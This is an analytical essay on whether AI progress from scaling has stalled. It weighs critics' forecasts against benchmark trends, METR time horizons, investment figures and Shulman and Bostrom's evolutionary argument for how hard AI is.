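The best-known forecast is Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). He wrote that deep learning was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". His evidence was that models larger than GPT-3 had improved little in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also pointed out that scaling laws are only observed trends, like Moore's law for computer chips, and that they measure how well a model predicts words rather than how much it understands. In one of his tests, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" when continuing a story about somebody who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it.

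Marcus thought AI needed a missing component, the manipulation of symbols by explicit rules, but he did not predict that AI would stop improving. He compared combining symbolic methods with neural networks to making steel, which is stronger than the iron and carbon in it. He cited a 2021 contest in which a purely symbolic program beat the best neural network by about three to one at NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon every time.

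Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence, which is a fair description of its main argument. But its suggestion that returns were already diminishing was wrong, at least for reasoning and common sense. GPT-4 came out a year after the essay and was much better at both, and Chollet, a critic of scaling, describes it as essentially a larger GPT-3 with more training data.

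### Later predictions

| Date | Who | Claim | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Press reports | Larger models are improving less than their developers expected | The next large model was a modest improvement, but models trained to reason improved quickly |
| March 2025 | AI researchers in a survey | Scaling up current approaches is unlikely to produce general intelligence | Unsettled |
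| September 2025 | Richard Sutton | Language models will lose to systems that learn from their own experience | Unsettled |
| November 2025 | Ilya Sutskever | Scaling alone is no longer enough, and AI needs new research | Large gains continued, with methods other than plain scaling |
| September 2026 | Yann LeCun | Language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence | Unsettled |

In November 2024 The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the reports of disappointing results from plain scaling turned out to be fairly accurate. But within months of those reports it was also clear that AI had not stalled. On a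 set of competition mathematics problems, the older GPT-4o scored 9.3%, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, and o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason before answering, scored 87.3%.

In a survey that was part of a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. A researcher could agree with this and still expect years of rapid progress, and then general intelligence from some new method. The result therefore does not necessarily predict a wall, though people often cite it as if it did.

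Sutton complained on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that language models learn what a person would say, whereas an animal acts, sees what happens and adjusts. His objection surprised people who thought of "The Bitter Lesson" as a defence of language models. He suspected that relying on human text would prove to be another case of building in human knowledge. He wants a more general learning method, so his criticism doesn't support people who want more hand-built parts.

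Sutskever, on the same podcast two months later, thought the field was returning from an "age of scaling" to an age of research. He worried mainly that models generalise much worse than people. A model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away, and he had founded a company to work towards one.

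These critics disagree about what current methods lack. Marcus wants symbols, Sutton wants learning from experience, and LeCun wants the world models in his six-module design. None of them predicted that scores would stop rising, so rising scores alone don't prove them wrong.

### The record to late 2026

Anyone who did expect a general halt has to explain the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Epoch AI calculates it from many tests by giving each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and then finding the values that best fit the formula

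expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. This allows comparisons between models that took different tests. It also means the index can keep rising after models have reached full marks on the easier tests.

| Model | Released | Index | Points gained per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
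| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The index does not level off in this table. But it measures progress over time, and developers were spending much more each year. The table would look the same if each point cost several times as much as the last, so it is good evidence that progress had not halted but weak evidence against diminishing returns on spending.

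Scores have also risen on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of 2,500 difficult academic questions. The best models scored under 10% when it appeared in January 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 48.4% without tools in February 2026. The early scores were low partly because the organisers had rejected questions that the models of the time could answer. Some of the official answers are wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the answers in chemistry and biology, so a perfect score may not be desirable.

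The most famous chart comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR times people on software tasks, then estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. This length is the model's 50% *time horizon*. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

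The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs tasks that are too hard for it, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks METR had. A few months later, METR estimated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) makes the more general point that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to measure them.

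In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus adds that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the Epoch index, which covers subjects beyond software. This is a good reason not to infer a sudden acceleration from METR's chart, but it isn't evidence of a wall, because the Epoch trend was itself quite steep.

### Succeeding more than half the time

Marcus mainly objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard. Few people would employ a programmer whose work failed half the time, and he notes that there are no figures for 95% or 99% success.

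METR's method allows a rough estimate. It assumes that the odds of success fall smoothly as tasks get longer, and in its original study in 2025 the 80% horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1 rather than even odds, so making the odds four times better requires tasks that are five times shorter. If the same relation holds at higher standards, the horizon for a success rate *p* is

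*h*(*p*) = *h*(50%) × ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^1.16

because 4^1.16 is 5. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have these horizons:

| Success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 95% | 32 minutes |
| 99% | 5 minutes |

The last two rows extend the formula well beyond what METR has tested, and an error or two in METR's tasks could make any estimate at 99% unreliable. Still, they show how much the horizon depends on the standard chosen. They also suggest that a stricter standard only delays when models reach a given horizon. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80% horizon was doubling about every four months. If the 95% horizon grew as fast, it would reach 16 hours after about five doublings, or a little under two years. Nobody knows whether it is growing that fast. Models might get better at long tasks while still making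 careless mistakes on short ones, as Marcus expects.

Results from real work are less impressive than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Even in October, the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed half the time were probably no more than about three hours long. METR had measured 16 hours or more for Mythos in the spring. The two figures come from different companies' models, but much of the difference is probably due to the tasks. METR's are self-contained and easy to check, whereas a task inside a company may depend on other people's unfinished work or have an unclear goal. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, as OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the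 time when monitoring training runs but only 25% when writing code for the systems that run its models.

The futurist Ramez Naam has emphasized this gap. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated in September 2026 that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also read the trend in success on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later figures don't support that reading for the year as a whole, since success roughly doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. The agents were better at four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had been at two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so at that modest level of success, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months.

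Naam put the objection differently in a later post, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He wrote that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew between June and October, but far more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario had implied. This version is more convincing. It is an argument against forecasts of superintelligence within a year or two, and one can accept it without believing that current methods will hit a wall. However, the figures are OpenAI's own estimates, and researchers may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

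The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027 because of the cost of training. Models that reason before answering owe much of their ability to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the steps behind successful attempts more likely. A long attempt may yield only one piece of information, whether the answer was right, while ordinary training gets feedback on every token. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that ten thousand times as much reinforcement learning improved a model about as much as letting it think a hundred times longer. Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a small part of their costs. Once it is the largest part, increasing it tenfold means spending nearly ten times as much overall. Ord is predicting diminishing returns, and the results for 2027 will be a reasonable test of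 his forecast unless developers find a cheaper method first.

### Did the later gains refute the critics?

Much of the progress since 2024 came from methods that developers added to plain scaling. They trained models by reinforcement learning, gave them tools such as a place to run code, and let them explore several approaches to a problem. Marcus calls this a vindication because he thinks much of the recent improvement came from symbolic tools such as code interpreters, verification programs and harnesses.

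He has a point about software. A coding agent runs the program it wrote, reads the error messages and tries again. The program that runs the code follows exact rules, as any symbolic system does, and agents would be much worse at coding without it.

Mathematics is a cleaner test because developers have tried both hybrid systems and more general language models. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested a hybrid system on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. People translated the problems into formal language, one neural network searched for proofs that the proof checker Lean would accept, and a partly symbolic program handled geometry. The system solved four of the six problems, which met the silver-medal standard, though it took up to three days on some of them. In 2025 DeepMind and OpenAI each overtook that result with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English.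 Both models solved five problems within the time allowed to human contestants, which met the gold-medal standard. OpenAI said its model had used no tools.

Critics' claim that pure scaling won't be enough has held up well, since no leading developer now relies on scaling alone. Marcus's more specific claim, that networks would need built-in machinery for symbols in order to reason, has held up less well, because models learned to carry out long chains of reasoning in words through the same gradient descent as before.

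Both positions become impossible to refute if Marcus can count every addition to a language model as the missing component and his opponents can count every system with a neural network in it as a success for scaling. It is more useful to ask how much knowledge of any particular subject the added part contains. A code interpreter contains no chemistry or geography, and reinforcement learning works wherever somebody can check the answer. These new components are general, like the memory that helped Astra, and there are few of them, so they give little support to the view that a mind needs a great many specialised ones.

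Current methods do fall short on tasks whose answers are hard to check. A program can be run against tests, but there is no quick way to test whether a company's strategy was wise. If models kept improving at mathematics and code but not at these harder-to-check tasks, that would be good evidence of a missing component.

### Running out of data and money

*Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the conclusions of a 12-member expert panel that reviewed five years of AI for Stanford University in November 2026. The panel thought scaling had driven the main advances but was running short of new, high-quality data, and that computation for the largest models cost too much. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving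 models more time to reason. Reinforcement learning already eases the data shortage in some fields, because a model's own attempts at a problem are new data.

Money may run short before current methods hit a technical limit, and Marcus (2026) now emphasises this form of his argument in *The great Generative AI unraveling*. He thinks that companies using similar techniques and data can't keep a lead over one another, so prices fall while training gets more expensive. Even if the models keep getting more reliable, they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars people are investing.

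The figures partly support him. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon together earn $60 billion to $70 billion a year from AI, against about $400 billion of capital spending in 2026, though not all of that spending is for AI. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by about 50% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 140% in an earlier quarter that year. Growth of 50% a quarter is still fast, and would make sales five times as large after a year. But OpenAI and Anthropic are expected to spend $1.3 trillion on computing by the end of 2030, and many customers are choosing cheaper models that are good enough.

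A shortage of money would slow research before it threatened existing products. *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and that only 27% of this went on serving paying users. Most of the rest paid for training, research and free users, which a company short of cash could cut. A technology can also survive its investors' losses. Telephone companies laid far more optical fibre in the 1990s than anyone needed, and several went bankrupt, but the internet now runs on their cables.

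A financial crash or a deliberate slowdown could hold back AI progress, but either would reveal almost nothing about what minds are made of. Világgazdaság reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next models by at least six weeks, to January, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed slowing development of the most advanced models for safety reasons. If the Epoch index flattens in 2027, people will have to find out whether developers were unable to go faster or chose to slow down.

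### What evolution's success implies

If a mind must be built from many parts, as the aggregation argument holds, current methods face a more basic limit than money. Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, note that the brain has more than 150 distinct areas and hundreds, if not thousands, of kinds of nerve cell. They conclude that any theory reducing intelligence to a single principle is "bound to fail".

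Others have concluded from the same history that engineers can surely produce intelligence, since blind evolution did. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines two versions of this argument. In the first, evolution's success shows that the problem isn't extremely difficult, so clever people will probably solve it. This also assumes that people are good at finding what evolution found, which evolution's success can't establish. In the second, engineers repeat evolution on a computer, and the paper estimates what that would take.

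1. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time. Giving each as many nerve cells as a fruit fly, 10⁵, makes 10²⁴.
2. Other animals might raise the total to 10²⁵. Early humans added very little, because there were so few of them.
3. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To simulate a billion years in one year, a computer has to run 10⁹ times faster than life, so it has to do the work of 10³⁴ nerve cells.
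4. The result depends on how many operations per second it takes to imitate one nerve cell.

| How detailed the imitation is | Operations per second for each cell | Operations per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of cells treated together | 1 | 10³⁴ |
| Very simple cells | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic cells | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Cells with many separate compartments | 10 billion | 10⁴⁴ |

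Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, but the low end seems to be a thousand times too small for the figures they start from. The fastest computer of the time performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. They estimated that the power of ordinary computers grew tenfold every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century of growth would make the fastest computer about 10¹⁵ times faster, which is still a thousand times too slow for the least demanding row of the table.

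This is a very pessimistic way to estimate what the project would require, as they explain. Evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence, and much of it went into things like the contest between parasites and immune systems. They thought avoiding such waste might save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to tell which.

A year on the machine in the top row would take about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations. That is several hundred trillion times the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates it took to train xAI's language model Grok 4 in 2025. The comparison makes gradient descent look better than it should, because Grok 4 isn't a person and it started from an enormous amount of text by people whose brains evolution had already built. But engineers can start from that text, which suggests that the computation needed to repeat evolution is a poor guide to where current methods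 will stop.

### Why evolution's success proves less than it seems

The fact that evolution produced intelligence on Earth might also tell us very little about how difficult that was. Suppose intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Intelligent beings on such a planet would look back and see that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence appeared on nearly every planet with life. This is an *observation selection effect*, which arises because nobody is around to notice the planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence.

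Exactly how little depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You wake up in a room without seeing its number.

- Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Heads and tails are equally likely at first. If you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, heads becomes 100 times more likely than tails, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people are after tails.
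- The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favours possibilities with more people in them. Tails starts out 100 times more likely, and learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even.

The self-indication assumption makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution would produce far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom are uneasy about drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that we evolved doesn't help settle whether intelligence evolves easily, and we have to look at the details of how it happened.

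Some form of intelligence evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. Intelligent observers will always find intelligence among their own ancestors, however unlikely it was to evolve, but this selection effect doesn't guarantee that they will find it in octopuses. So getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal probably doesn't take extraordinary luck. Octopuses are better evidence for this than crows, because the common ancestor of crows and apes already had a proper brain. But they don't show how likely nerve cells were to evolve in the first place, since all these animals inherited them, or how likely human intelligence was, since it has evolved only once.

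The other detail is timing, and it bears directly on how many parts a mind needs. Call a step *hard* if it would usually take longer than the whole time a planet is habitable. If intelligence needs *n* hard steps in a row, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among the planets that do produce intelligence within their habitable time *T*, the share that have done so by time *t* is

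(*t* / *T*)ⁿ

The Earth took about 4.5 billion years and probably has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, so *t*/*T* is 4.5/5.6, or about 0.8.

| Hard steps | Share of successful planets finishing as early as the Earth did |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 3 in 10 billion |

If our ancestors had needed a hundred strokes of extraordinary luck, we should expect to be very close to the end of the Earth's habitable period, and we don't seem to be. The model makes strong assumptions, such as that a step is equally likely to happen at any time and that no disaster undoes it, but it is still quite good evidence against the idea that a mind consists of hundreds of parts that were each nearly impossible for evolution to find. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step probably happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from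 those of chimpanzees.

The model leaves room for thousands of parts that were each fairly easy to find. Most defenders of the aggregation argument probably have this in mind, but it weakens their prediction. Gradient descent has more to guide it than blind mutation does, so it may also be able to find a part that mutation could find without much luck. To argue that current methods will hit a wall because a mind has many parts, one would have to name a part that training can't produce, or can't produce from the available data, and explain why.

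Shulman and Bostrom mention one way a promising method could lead nowhere. An early kind of nervous system might spread so quickly that it fills every niche where a better kind could have evolved. They think engineers could get stuck like this too, although people can change their approach more easily than animals can. Marcus has complained since 2022 that deep learning gets nearly all the research money. If he is right about what is missing, the field could stall for lack of alternatives even though a way forward exists. Investors have at least begun to hedge against this by giving LeCun a billion dollars.
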